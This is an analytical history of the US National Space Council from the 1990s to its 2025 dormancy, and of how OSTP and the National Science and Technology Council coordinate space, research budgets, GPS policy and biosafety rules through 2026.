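By 1992 Brian Dailey had succeeded Albrecht. Under him the council led talks with the new Russian government on space cooperation, and its advisory board produced three reports on rockets, the space industry and policy after the Cold War. The board finished them around the time Bush lost the election. In February 1993 Dailey defended the council's record before a House committee by pointing to seven presidential space directives and six outside assessments. That is a substantial list, but it does not show what any agency did differently as a result.

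Bill Clinton had promised to shrink the White House staff. Hogan writes that Clinton disbanded the council within weeks of taking office and asked Gore, now vice president, to direct space policy. The council still existed in law, however, because Clinton had only left it without staff, whereas Nixon had legally abolished the first space council. That November, Clinton put the council's duties under his new National Science and Technology Council. Congress did not object enough to force a change, and it is not obvious how it could have.

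Goldin was probably the council's most lasting contribution to NASA. He stayed on under Clinton, the highest-ranking Bush appointee to do so, though he no longer had a council to answer to. In February 1993 Clinton's budget director told him the administration planned to cut NASA's funding by a fifth and cancel the space station. Goldin won a few days' delay, had his staff sketch three cheaper designs, and saved the station by accepting a $7 billion cut over five years.

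The statute remained in force through the Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama presidencies. In late 2016 the U.S. Code still set the pay for the council's executive secretary, a post that had been empty for more than two decades. In its 2017 order reviving the council, the White House noted that no one had ever formally disestablished it.

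## The space council's revival in 2017 and its replacement in 2025

Because the 1988 law was still in force, Donald Trump could bring back the space council without asking Congress. Barack Obama could have done so too, and promised to in 2008. In February 2009 his science adviser told senators he had no doubt it would happen. But according to the Congressional Research Service, Obama's administration decided that OSTP and the National Security Council could together do the work. Two advisers to Trump's campaign promised to revive the council in October 2016, and Mark Albrecht, who had run its staff under Quayle, joined Trump's transition team.

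On June 30, 2017, Trump signed the order reviving the National Space Council, with Vice President Mike Pence as chairman. *Renewing America's Proud Legacy of Leadership in Space* (2021), the council's account of its own work, reprints the order. It gave the council much the same duties and limits as Bush's order had. The council could ask agencies to lend it people and office support, and it had to work out procedures with the National Security Council for military matters.

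Former White House officials welcomed the revival partly because so few White House staff worked on space. One of them, Damon Wells, told a symposium that July that the National Security Council had had one person working on it, with only a couple more at OSTP and OMB, SpaceNews reported. By then OSTP had no director and had lost many of its staff.

The evening before the symposium, the White House announced that Scott Pace, the symposium's moderator, would be the council's executive secretary. Pace ran the Space Policy Institute at George Washington University and had worked at both NASA and OSTP. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New National Space Council Has Promise, Risk*, he had warned that a council could become another layer of bureaucracy and said it did not need a large staff. He had a staff of several people and, according to Pace (2022), worked directly for Pence.

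The council met eight times between October 2017 and December 2020. Pence held the meetings in public, at places like the Kennedy Space Center and a Smithsonian museum. Cabinet members are unlikely to settle a real dispute in front of an audience, so Pace's staff and the agencies presumably did that beforehand, and each meeting gave them a deadline.

Pence also set up the Users' Advisory Group, which Congress had required in 1990 so that the council would hear from industry. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether the earlier council had ever created one. The new group first met in June 2018, while the council was working on regulations that affected space companies. Industry's advisory role carried some risk of regulatory capture, although the law required it.

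### The Space Policy Directives

Trump issued the council's main products as numbered Space Policy Directives. The council's report lists six:

| Directive | Signed | Main instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 11, 2017 | NASA to lead a return to the Moon, followed by missions to Mars |
| 2 | May 24, 2018 | Commerce and Transportation to simplify licensing for commercial space companies |
| 3 | June 18, 2018 | Commerce to take over basic satellite-tracking services for civil and commercial operators |
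| 4 | February 19, 2019 | The Pentagon to draft a law creating a Space Force |
| 5 | September 4, 2020 | Agencies to promote cybersecurity principles for space systems |
| 6 | December 16, 2020 | Agencies to pursue nuclear power and propulsion in space |

A seventh followed in the last days of Trump's term.

The first directive came from a recommendation the council adopted at its first meeting. In March 2019 the council also recommended landing Americans on the Moon by 2024. Most observers thought that date unrealistic, according to the news site SpacePolicyOnline in *Trump Issues Executive Order to Ensure U.S. Space Superiority* (2025), and it later slipped to 2027. But the goal lasted, unlike Bush's Moon and Mars plan, and the Biden White House endorsed NASA's lunar programme within weeks of taking office. It is hard to say how much of this was the council's doing, since a president who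 wanted a Moon landing could have ordered one without it.

The second directive is better evidence of steering, because few presidents would spend much time on satellite licences. In May 2020 the Commerce Department dropped most of its restrictions on how licensed companies could operate satellites that photograph the Earth, and barred the government from adding conditions to a licence after issuing it. That October the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced its separate launch and reentry regulations with a single rule. The council's report presents both rules as results of its recommendations. The agencies might eventually have modernised these regulations anyway, and the report does not mention whether any agency objected.

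### Moving space traffic to the Commerce Department

The Defense Department has historically tracked objects in orbit and warned satellite operators about possible collisions. At the council's second meeting, in February 2018, Pence told Pace to work with the members on a strategy for managing this traffic. Trump signed the third directive less than four months later. George W. Bush's 2006 space policy had taken three years, though it covered many more subjects.

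The directive made Commerce the government's point of contact for civil and commercial operators so the Pentagon could concentrate on military work. By January 2021 Commerce was setting up a presence at a military space operations centre in California and building an open catalogue of objects in orbit. NASA had updated the government's standards for limiting orbital debris for the first time since 2001.

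Progress after that was slow. In December 2025, seven and a half years after the directive, Commerce's Office of Space Commerce was still working with private companies on its traffic system. The second directive had also told Commerce to give the office a higher rank, and Commerce had asked Congress to let it report directly to the secretary. The office began doing so only after Trump ordered the move in August 2025, by which time the council was no longer active.

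This decision is among the easiest to trace in the history of space councils. Pence gave the instruction at a council meeting, the council's staff led the work and the president signed the result. It is less clear whether the council overcame any resistance. The Pentagon may have been glad to hand over a service for commercial operators, although someone still had to arrange the transfer.

### The Space Force

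The council deserves less credit for the Space Force. The Secure World Foundation's *Leveraging a Whole-of-Government Approach to Drive Space Policy Leadership* lists laying the foundation for the new service among the council's key achievements. But The Space Review's *The National Space Council gets to work* reported that a proposal for a "Space Corps" within the Air Force was already circulating in July 2017, before the council had met.

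Trump told the Pentagon to start creating a separate service on June 18, 2018, the day he signed the traffic directive at the council's third meeting. The fourth directive, eight months later, formally asked the defence secretary for draft legislation. The Pentagon sent its draft to Congress ten days later, so it must have already done most of the work. Congress passed the law, Trump signed it on December 20, 2019, and the new service started within the Department of the Air Force.

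By the end of 2020, more than 16,000 military and civilian personnel had been assigned to the Space Force. The Pentagon had changed course, but the president gave the order and Congress provided the legal authority. Pence and Pace probably helped keep the work moving between the two. The law also protected the Space Force from the next president, which a directive could not have done. The Space Review pointed out in 2021 that Joe Biden would have needed an act of Congress to undo the Space Force but was free to stop using the council.

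### The council under Kamala Harris

Biden kept the council, with Vice President Kamala Harris as chair. His order of December 1, 2021, which the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* reprints, added the secretaries of the interior, agriculture, labor and education and the White House climate adviser. It also let the chair recommend space budgets to OMB and comment on agencies' requests, which Pence's order had not.

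Harris's council had more formal power, but it met only three times, the last in December 2023. It published a framework of space priorities in December 2021. The Secure World Foundation also credits it with reforming export controls on space technology and developing proposals for regulating new kinds of commercial activity.

These proposals addressed a gap in oversight. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for authorising and supervising what their companies do in space, but no American agency had clear authority over newer activities such as repairing satellites or mining the Moon. Congress had asked the White House for a solution in 2015. The council sent its proposal to Congress on November 15, 2023, less than an hour before a House committee was due to start work on a Republican bill on the same subject. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *A Second Trump National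 Space Council Would Be Busy* (2025), the committee waited two weeks and then approved the Republican version on a party-line vote. Neither proposal went any further.

It is hard to identify an agency that behaved very differently because of Harris's council. Export controls are the best candidate, but *(Still) Awaiting Launch* (2026), an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, suggests that their reform is unfinished. Under Biden, the United States also promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth. By May 2025, 38 countries had made this commitment, according to the Secure World Foundation. The promise restrains the Pentagon, but it is unclear how much the council contributed to it.

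### Nobody in charge

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and left the council idle. A veteran of space policy complained to the trade publication Payload that April, "No space council, no space person". Trump was talking about sending people to Mars, while OMB proposed to cut NASA's budget by 24 per cent. Payload's *The Eternal Return of the National Space Council?* (2025) reported that the Aerospace Industries Association's main request was for someone in the Executive Office of the President to coordinate space policy.

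Trump seemed likely to keep the council, as the association wanted. In April he boasted about having revived it in his first term, and in May Politico reported that he would keep it. SpacePolicyOnline could not confirm that anyone had made a final decision.

Payload also reported that SpaceX's top lobbyist, Mat Dunn, had pushed after the election to get rid of the council because it was an alternative centre of power. Rumours in May linked the council's return to Elon Musk's expected departure from the White House, where SpaceX's chief executive was working as a special government employee. These reports do not prove that SpaceX kept the council closed, and it stayed closed after May.

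NASA and the Pentagon have long had a similar reason to dislike space councils, which can come between them and the president. The argument is stronger for NASA. James Webb objected to the first council for this reason, and senior NASA officials resented the second council's staff. The record shows more indifference than resentment at the Pentagon. A defence secretary who can easily see the president has little reason to fear a space council or to use one. Scientific American's *U.S. Revives National Space Council after Quarter-Century Absence* (2017) noted that the council had sometimes had little power to change how agencies worked, particularly in military affairs.

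An agency with less access may view a council differently. Bhavya Lal, a senior NASA official until 2023, told SpacePolicyOnline in 2025 that NASA could benefit from a council that made the case for its programmes to OMB. She gave the example of nuclear power in space, because it involves several agencies and needs a lot of money. NASA's view of a council as an ally or a barrier probably depends on whether the vice president takes NASA's side.

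### The December 2025 order

On December 18, 2025, Trump signed a broad order on space policy. The White House's *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (2025) set goals that included a Moon landing by 2028 and a nuclear reactor ready to launch to the Moon by 2030. It put Michael Kratsios, the president's science assistant and director of OSTP, in charge of coordinating the work, and made the national security adviser responsible for carrying out a space security strategy. Obama had divided the work in roughly the same way.

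The order also revoked Biden's 2021 order on the council, but it could not repeal the 1988 statute that provides for the council. An edition of the U.S. Code that predates Trump's order shows no repeal of that law, and there is no sign that Congress has repealed it since. The statute makes the vice president the chair, so JD Vance had held the post since January without being appointed. Via Satellite (2025) was therefore not quite right in law when it reported that the order revoked the council itself and that Trump had not appointed a chair in his second term.

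The council is therefore dormant again. The statute names only a chair, and the order that listed the other members is no longer in force, so on paper Vance is the only member.

Pace told SpacePolicyOnline that the new order was "comprehensive" and "well done", because it left most of the first-term decisions in place and focused on carrying them out. The order did change the traffic directive's promise that basic tracking services would be free of direct user fees. Pace thought the new wording looked fine but expected questions about what counted as a basic service.

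### OSTP takes over

Foust's SpaceNews article *OSTP taking on space policy coordination work in place of National Space Council* (2026) gave the first detailed account of the new arrangement. Charlie Powell, OSTP's assistant director for space and spectrum, told a symposium on March 12 that the office was now the "coordinator and integrator of space policy" and described its staff as "good advocates for individual agency equities", meaning the agencies' interests. Albrecht would not have described his job that way. Advocating for agencies may make OSTP easier for them to work with, but a coordinator sometimes has to overrule them.

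OSTP was already behind schedule. The December order had given Kratsios 60 days, until mid-February, to issue guidance on nuclear power in space, but OSTP didn't publish it until mid-April. The guidance did divide the work among agencies. NASA would first develop a medium-sized reactor with industry, and the Pentagon would support that effort before running its own competition. The Energy Department would supply nuclear expertise and do research that both could use. Congress had wanted the first space council to help the president assign work this way.

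Kratsios also had 120 days to propose changes to the national policy on space transportation, which Obama last revised in 2013. That deadline passed in April, and in May Powell said the document was "a month or so behind" but mature, according to Pflughoeft in the magazine Aerospace America. OSTP had asked senior and technical staff in the agencies what it would take to reach 1,000 launches a year, including which regulations and neglected repairs were obstacles.

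### The August 2026 transportation policy

Trump signed a new space transportation policy on August 20, 2026. The White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026) says that American launch sites must be able to support more than 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030. There were 176 orbital launch attempts from American soil in 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *White House Releases New Space Transportation Policy* (2026), though that figure leaves out reentries.

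The policy divides the work among agencies and gives them deadlines:

- The Interior Department has 90 days to find federal land for an additional reentry site.
- The State and Commerce Departments have 120 days to update export policies and controls as needed.
- The Pentagon has 180 days to write rules for scheduling launches at federal sites, and the Transportation Department has the same time to identify possible new sites.
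- Commerce and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) have 180 days to report on radio frequencies for launches.

Kratsios coordinates all of this, and an agency that wants an exemption must send its request to the president through him. That gives OSTP some control over access to the president, which Webb had feared the council would have. Kratsios and the national security adviser must jointly review requests to launch or land foreign spacecraft in the United States for commercial purposes and send the president a recommendation within 60 days.

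Agencies responded quickly. On August 25 the FAA asked for ideas about new launch sites, and the FCC asked whether launch companies needed more radio frequencies. Hunton's *The Golden Age of Space Transportation Is Here* (2026), a law firm's briefing, described a coordinated push across the government. Inman, Baumgaertner and colleagues wrote in *U.S. Space Dominance* (2026), an alert from another law firm, that implementation had "proceeded swiftly". The timing suggests that someone had coordinated the agencies in advance. But requesting comments is easier than the work that remains, and most of the deadlines fall between December 2026 and April 2027.

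On the day Trump signed the policy, Commerce also announced a trial scheme for authorising new kinds of space activity. Harris's council had failed to get its own proposal for this through Congress. Commerce was acting on Trump's August 2025 order, which had called for a proposal by January. The scheme doesn't change the law, so it avoids a fight in Congress. It is voluntary, and its certificates have no direct legal effect, so companies still need all their existing licences.

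Coordination seems to have mostly moved to OSTP, after nearly a year with very little of it. OSTP took eight months to produce the transportation policy, twice as long as Pence's council took to produce its space traffic policy, but the new policy gives work to far more agencies. It also extends to the FCC, which was not a named member of either Pence's or Harris's council. The Secure World Foundation had recommended including the FCC in the council's discussions.

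The change also had drawbacks. Pence's council brought the defence secretary, the head of NASA and the budget director together under a vice president, and its public meetings let outsiders see what it had recommended. OSTP has no equivalent forum for space, and Kratsios is also responsible for the rest of science and technology. Industry has also lost its statutory advisory role, since the Users' Advisory Group has no working council to advise.

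SpaceX has less reason to object to the new national space policy. Musk had talked about launching 1,000 times a year before that rate became national policy. The policy also directs agencies to favour commercial launches and avoid competing with them. Musk responded that SpaceX was aiming for 30 or more Starship flights a day by 2030 (Dinner, *Trump signs new national space policy*, 2026). Other launch companies benefit from the same provisions, and the policy requires several ways of getting government satellites into orbit where possible. Nothing in the public record shows SpaceX steering OSTP's work, but the policy deserves some suspicion because it is so favourable to the company that lobbied against the council.

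The policy does little to address the complaint of April 2025 that nobody was weighing the competing demands on the space budget. It directs the Pentagon and NASA to coordinate their spending on launch sites but gives them no money for it. It also leaves OMB's budget powers untouched, as Trump's 2017 order had done. Biden's order had given the vice president a formal say in agencies' budget requests, but Kratsios did not inherit that power when Trump revoked the order.

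## The Office of Science and Technology Policy and its interagency council

The Office of Science and Technology Policy, which took over space coordination in December 2025, began with a single adviser. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, Eisenhower made James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, his full-time science adviser. Killian also chaired the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of scientists from outside the government. He had no agency to defend, so Eisenhower could ask him whether the military's technical claims were true.

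Kennedy gave the adviser a permanent staff in 1962 by creating the Office of Science and Technology. Its director, Jerome Wiesner, was also Kennedy's special assistant and chaired both the outside committee and a council where agencies were supposed to coordinate their research. This arrangement depended on the president wanting scientific advice, and Nixon came to want less of it. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the advisory committee, had testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that Nixon supported. In 1973 Nixon abolished the office, accepted the customary resignations of the committee's members and appointed nobody to replace them. The National Science Foundation (NSF) took over the civilian work, and its director, Guyford Stever, became science adviser in addition to his existing job.

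Gerald Ford wanted a science adviser in the White House again. According to the Congressional Research Service, he chose to do this by legislation instead of an executive order, and on May 11, 1976, he signed the act that established the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The act also set up an interagency council, a committee of outside advisers and a panel that brought in state and local officials.

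Those other bodies lost their statutory basis within two years, and only OSTP kept its own. Jimmy Carter used reorganization powers granted by Congress to abolish the outside committee and to place the interagency council and the state and local panel under an executive order. Establishing a body by statute therefore gave it less protection than it appeared to.

### Advice on budgets

The 1976 act makes the OSTP director an adviser on almost any subject with a scientific side, from the economy to foreign relations. The director also evaluates the federal research effort and helps the president provide "general leadership and coordination" of it. But the director has no direct authority over the agencies or OMB.

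Blevins describes OSTP's part in each year's budget:

1. OSTP asks agencies what their research priorities should be, then issues a joint memorandum with OMB on the administration's priorities.
2. Agencies prepare their requests. OSTP advises them, but they send the finished requests to OMB without OSTP's review.
3. OSTP helps OMB check the requests against the priorities, and comments while agencies negotiate with OMB.
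4. The president, the OMB director and the cabinet make the final choices, with OSTP advising on quality.

OSTP therefore has the most influence early on, before any agency has lost money. The fiscal year 2027 budget is a good example. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that Kratsios and Russell Vought, the OMB director, put AI and quantum computing at the top of the priorities they sent agencies in September 2025. The following spring, the administration proposed raising AI spending at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, from $56 million to $73 million, but cutting NIST's quantum work by $28 million, to $62 million. Those figures come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a hearing at which Kratsios had to defend the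 request. The request would also cut NSF's regular budget from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion.

Quantum research may have done better at agencies other than NIST, but a place at the top of OSTP's list did not protect a programme from a large proposed cut.

Congress could give OSTP more influence over research budgets. The Congressional Research Service has discussed requiring agencies to show their research budgets to OSTP before OMB sees them, and letting OSTP move money between priorities. It warned that agencies might respond by no longer labelling programmes as science, and that they could receive conflicting instructions from OSTP and OMB.

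### Rank, vacancies and borrowed staff

OSTP has usually changed from one president to the next. In the table, "lent staff" includes agency employees on temporary assignment, people on loan from universities and similar institutions, and fellows whose salaries often come from outside the government.

| Presidency | Wait for a confirmed director | Also Assistant to the President? | Posts OSTP paid for | Lent staff |
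|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | Days | Yes | 36 at the mid-1990s peak | About 60 near the end |
| George W. Bush | 9 months | No | 20 to 33 | 30 to 40 agency staff a year |
| Obama | 2 months | Yes | 20 to 33 | About 30, rising to 70 |
| Trump, first term | Almost 2 years | No | 19 in 2018 | 43 of 71 people in February 2020 |
| Biden | 4 months | Yes, with cabinet rank | About 33 in 2022 | No published total |
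| Trump, second term | 2 months | Yes | 24 in 2025, about 33 in 2026 | No published total |

The office stayed active during the long vacancy under Trump. In June 2018, when OSTP still had no director, the White House created a select committee of agency officials to coordinate research on AI. Kratsios, then a more junior technology adviser, joined OSTP's leadership the following year.

High rank did not guarantee stability either. Biden was the first president to put his science adviser in the cabinet, but that adviser, Eric Lander, resigned in February 2022 after a White House investigation found credible evidence that he had bullied his staff. Biden divided Lander's duties between two people, and OSTP had no confirmed director until September. Blevins also found that Biden had no Senate-confirmed associate directors in early 2023, although the law allows four. Obama had filled all four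 posts and Trump one. Unconfirmed deputies ran Biden's policy teams instead, which gave Congress less say over them.

OSTP is a small office that can cover many subjects because agencies lend it staff. A staff list from October 2022 had 136 names, roughly four times the number of posts in OSTP's own budget. Agencies pay for the people they lend, so OSTP can grow without asking Congress for money. But most of these people leave after a year or two and take their knowledge of past disputes with them. Some science policy experts have wanted OSTP to have more career staff, as OMB does, partly so it would not have to start again after each election.

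Lending staff also gives outsiders a way to influence OSTP. In 2022 Politico reported that money from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, had indirectly paid the salaries of two OSTP officials, including its chief of staff for six weeks. The money went through a scientists' organisation. Schmidt had financial interests in AI, which OSTP was working on. OSTP's former general counsel had raised concerns about conflicts of interest in internal emails, and Senator Charles Grassley asked the office for its records in January 2023. This is the clearest risk of capture in OSTP's record, and it arose because the office was short of money, though none of this proves that a decision changed to suit Schmidt.

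The shortage persists. Congress gave OSTP $7.965 million in fiscal year 2023, and the administration requested exactly the same amount for 2027.

### The National Science and Technology Council

President Clinton created the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) by executive order in November 1993. It consists of the vice president, the heads of agencies with large scientific responsibilities, and senior White House officials. The president is supposed to chair it and the science adviser to manage it.

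In practice, the president and cabinet members rarely attend the council's meetings, and committees co-chaired by OSTP and agency officials do the work. Below these committees are dozens of subcommittees and working groups, made up mostly of lower-ranking staff. These groups can exchange information and write a joint research plan, but they are unlikely to settle a dispute between two cabinet secretaries.

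The council has no budget of its own. Agencies paid about $17 million towards its activities in fiscal year 2018, under an arrangement that officials call "Pass the Hat", and assigned it 17 staff.

Under Clinton, the NSTC could turn its work into presidential decisions. It issued six review directives to gather information and options from agencies, and Clinton signed eight decision directives that set new policy. Several of the eight concerned space because Clinton had given the NSTC the space council's duties. The Congressional Research Service found that the NSTC had produced nothing equivalent since Clinton left office.

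### The 1996 policy on the Global Positioning System

The Air Force developed the Global Positioning System (GPS). For years the Pentagon deliberately degraded the civilian signal so that enemies could not aim weapons with it. This practice, called selective availability, limited civilian receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres. The military turned it off during the 1991 Gulf War, when many of its own troops were using civilian receivers. By the mid-1990s the Coast Guard and the FAA were spending money on ground stations to broadcast corrections for the errors the Pentagon had introduced.

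Businesses that wanted to build products around GPS worried instead that the Pentagon might degrade the signal further or that the government might start charging for it.

OSTP asked the RAND Corporation to study the choices. RAND then ran a research centre that Congress had created to support the office, and Scott Pace, later the executive secretary of Trump's space council, led the study. A National Research Council committee separately recommended in 1995 that the Pentagon stop degrading the signal immediately. OSTP and the National Security Council staff worked with the agencies on a common policy, and Clinton signed it in March 1996 as the NSTC's sixth decision directive. It settled several questions at once:

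- The civilian signal would be available worldwide, continuously and without direct user fees.
- The government intended to end selective availability within ten years. From 2000, the president would decide every year whether to continue it.
- The Pentagon would keep running the satellites, and would find ways to deny GPS to an enemy without unduly disrupting civilian use.
- The Transportation Department would lead on civilian matters, and the State Department would handle agreements with other countries.
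- The Defense and Transportation Departments would jointly chair a permanent board to manage the system.

The Pentagon gave up a practice it had defended, though it got time to prepare. Requiring an annual decision was clever, because selective availability would no longer continue by default. Clinton had it turned off at the beginning of May 2000, the first year in which he had to decide. Civilian receivers became roughly ten times more accurate overnight.

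George W. Bush replaced the directive in 2004, but kept the signal free and put deputy secretaries in charge of the joint board. In 2007 he accepted the Pentagon's recommendation to buy new satellites that could not degrade the signal in this way. Because the hardware would lack the feature, a later president would have found this decision harder to reverse than the 1996 directive, which could easily be revoked.

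This is the best example of steering in OSTP's record. The decision was important to several agencies but too technical to occupy Clinton for long, and it changed how the military ran a major system. A small group of White House staff deserves more of the credit than the cabinet-level council named on the directive. OSTP also needed the National Security Council staff, who had more standing with the Pentagon. And the Pentagon was developing ways to jam GPS in a war zone, which made selective availability less valuable to it each year.

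In 1994 Clinton used another NSTC directive to order the Commerce and Defense Departments to merge their weather satellite programmes, but the partnership did not work. The two departments wanted different things from the satellites, and the estimated cost more than doubled. In 2010 Obama's White House split the programme up after a review that OSTP helped lead.

### Research programmes with their own laws

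The NSTC's most durable work is in programmes that Congress has written into law. The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 set up what is now the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme. The National Nanotechnology Initiative started under Clinton in 2000 and got its own act in 2003. Each has an interagency subcommittee that sets its direction and a national coordination office that organises meetings, writes plans and prepares the annual report to Congress.

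Agencies share the cost of these offices in proportion to their research spending in the field. In fiscal year 2020 they paid $4.4 million for the computing office and $2.9 million for the nanotechnology office. A similar office for climate research cost $8.1 million. These sums are small, but together they are about twice OSTP's own budget, and they do not depend on whether a president has filled the director's post. The research money stays in the agencies' budgets.

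A programme can last without redirecting much of that money. PCAST, the president's panel of outside science advisers, reviewed the computing programme in 2010 and concluded that the country was spending far less on computing research than the budget figures indicated, because agencies were counting computers and software they had bought for research in other fields. The coordination office had been collecting these figures for years, but it couldn't make agencies count accurately, let alone spend differently.

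The National Academies, the parent body of the National Research Council, have also reviewed both programmes. In 1995 a committee called for a stronger computing office with a full-time head, because its first director was also running the National Library of Medicine. It still preferred cooperation between agencies to central control. In 2020 another committee warned that other countries were catching up in nanotechnology, and recommended keeping the initiative but redesigning it. The 2003 nanotechnology act requires regular reviews, which is one advantage of having a statute.

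GAO examined OSTP's coordination more broadly in a series of reports between 2013 and 2021. In July 2022 it told the acting director that three priority recommendations were still open. It wanted OSTP to use the NSTC's committees more effectively and to develop ways to track what agencies had achieved. The second request is a serious criticism, because if OSTP could not follow the agencies' progress, it could not know whether its plans had changed anything.

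### The National AI Initiative Office

Congress tried to give AI research a similar structure in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. The act created an interagency committee, a committee of outside advisers, and a National AI Initiative Office inside OSTP to support them. The office was also to act as the government's contact point on AI research and encourage agencies to use new technology. It opened in the last days of Trump's first term under the computer scientist Lynne Parker, and Biden kept her on.

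The office survived a change of president, but Parker left in 2022, and by February 2023 the office was part of OSTP's technology team. The US chief technology officer was supposed to lead that team, but Biden had not nominated one. He then created a separate White House council to coordinate his 2023 order on AI, an early sign that the statutory office would not be central to AI policy.

The AI office differs from the older programmes partly because it is newer, whereas the computing office has had three decades to become part of the agencies' routine. The AI office was also in an awkward position because AI soon became one of the most important subjects in government, and presidents tend to give such subjects to people close to them. The act gave the office a research job, with no power over safety standards or over how agencies bought and used AI.

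The AI office still exists in law, although the act ends the whole initiative after ten years. There is little public sign that it steered anything in 2026. The House committee's briefing that July covered OSTP's leadership, funding and staffing without mentioning the AI office. The same budget request would have given $27 million to NIST's AI testing centre, more than three times OSTP's entire budget. Somebody at OSTP may still be doing the AI office's work under another name, so this does not prove that the office is dormant.

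### OSTP and PCAST in 2026

Kratsios has more authority than most of his predecessors. He holds both the Senate-confirmed post and the personal title, and he has run technology policy in the White House before. His office now publishes its own numbered series, the National Science and Technology Memoranda. OSTP's *Science*, a page on its recent work, lists six:

| Number | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Standards for government science |
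| 2 | Research priorities for fiscal year 2027 |
| 3 | Nuclear power in space |
| 4 | Foreign copying of American AI models by training on their output |
| 5 | Research priorities for fiscal year 2028 |
| 6 | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

Two of the six documents in the series are the budget memoranda that OSTP and OMB were already writing together, so the series is less of a revival of Clinton's directives than it looks. The space memorandum, at least, divided new work among agencies.

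OSTP also published a national security technology strategy in August 2026 that named undersea warfare, space and AI as battlefield priorities (Smith, 2026, *OSTP Issues National Security Science, Tech Strategy*). A month earlier, Kratsios had argued in a long report that American research was too centred on established institutions and not enough on individual researchers (AIP, 2026, *The Week of July 27, 2026*). It is too early to tell whether either document will change what agencies fund.

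The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) has been slower to start work. George H. W. Bush created it in 1990, and every president since has re-established it. Its members come from outside the government, so it can't coordinate agencies, though it can tell the president when their coordination is failing. It published 18 reports under George W. Bush and 36 under Obama. In his first term, Trump appointed no members until October 2019, and the council had published nothing when the Congressional Research Service counted its reports in 2020.

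Trump re-established PCAST in January 2025, within days of returning to office, but did not name the first outside members until March 25, 2026 (White House, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors on Science*, 2026). The new council reported on AI risk the same year.

PCAST is not very independent. The president's science adviser co-chairs it, whereas most federal advisory committees have a chair from outside the administration. The Congressional Research Service thought this could put the adviser in an awkward position if members disagreed with White House policy, but might also make the White House more likely to act on their advice.

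### Safety rules for biology

OSTP has mostly coordinated research, which agencies usually join willingly because they hope to get funding. Safety rules are harder to coordinate because they restrict what agencies and their grantees can do. OSTP issued two such rules in the spring of 2024.

The first covered synthetic DNA. Laboratories can order DNA with a specified sequence from commercial suppliers, and someone with enough skill could try to build a dangerous virus from such orders. Many suppliers already screened orders voluntarily. Biden's October 2023 order on AI gave OSTP 180 days to write a screening framework, because AI might make it easier to design or make a pathogen. OSTP released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024, almost exactly on time.

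OSTP could not regulate the companies, so it used a condition on research funding. Scientists with federal life sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers certified their own compliance, and no government laboratory checked whether their screening worked. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, promised updates if the company's compliance changed.

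A week after the framework, OSTP issued a policy on risky research with pathogens. It replaced a patchwork of older rules and divided the research into two categories. The stricter category covered experiments that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, and required review by the funding department as well as the university and the funding agency. OSTP gave everyone a year to prepare, until May 6, 2025.

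On May 5, 2025, Trump signed an order on biological research requiring OSTP to replace the pathogen policy within 120 days and revise or replace the DNA framework within 90. He also directed agencies to suspend research that might make pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research, until the new policy was ready.

OSTP missed both deadlines. The pathogen policy appeared in late July 2026, almost eleven months late. The DNA policy followed on November 5, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* puts at 15 months late. In the meantime, the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) could only tell laboratories, in its *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, that a replacement was coming.

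### What replaced the 2024 rules

The new pathogen policy is stricter than the old one. Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) describes a ban on federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. The ban also covers reviving extinct pathogens and building "mirror life", microbes made from mirror images of natural molecules. Funding agencies used to review their own projects, but an independent board will now review those that might fall under the policy. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

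The independent board could be a real case of steering, because it takes a decision away from agencies that have an interest in funding research. But agencies had 120 days to write the detailed guidance, so most of the board's powers had yet to be put into practice in the autumn. Scientists disagree about whether the policy is workable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thought its wording was so vague that it could prove either too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease.

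They have some reason to worry about overreach. Forty projects the government paused in 2025 remained on hold, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Those pauses followed from Trump's order, so they are more evidence of the president's power over agencies than of OSTP's.

The DNA policy kept the basic idea of the 2024 framework and added checks on compliance. Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy DNA from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. NIST will test the screening software instead of relying on the companies' word. Laboratory machines that print DNA must not run a job unless approved software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. A violation by one researcher can count against the whole university.

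Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but pointed out that a terrorist could order many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. Gronvall noted that the policy applies only to new DNA-printing machines, not the many already in use. Both comments appear in Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*.

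NIST's funding may be a bigger problem. The policy gives NIST a great deal of work to do in under a year, subject to available funding. Seven months earlier, the administration had proposed cutting funding for NIST's biotechnology work by $19 million, to $38 million. OSTP can assign work to other agencies, but OMB and Congress decide whether those agencies have the money to do it.

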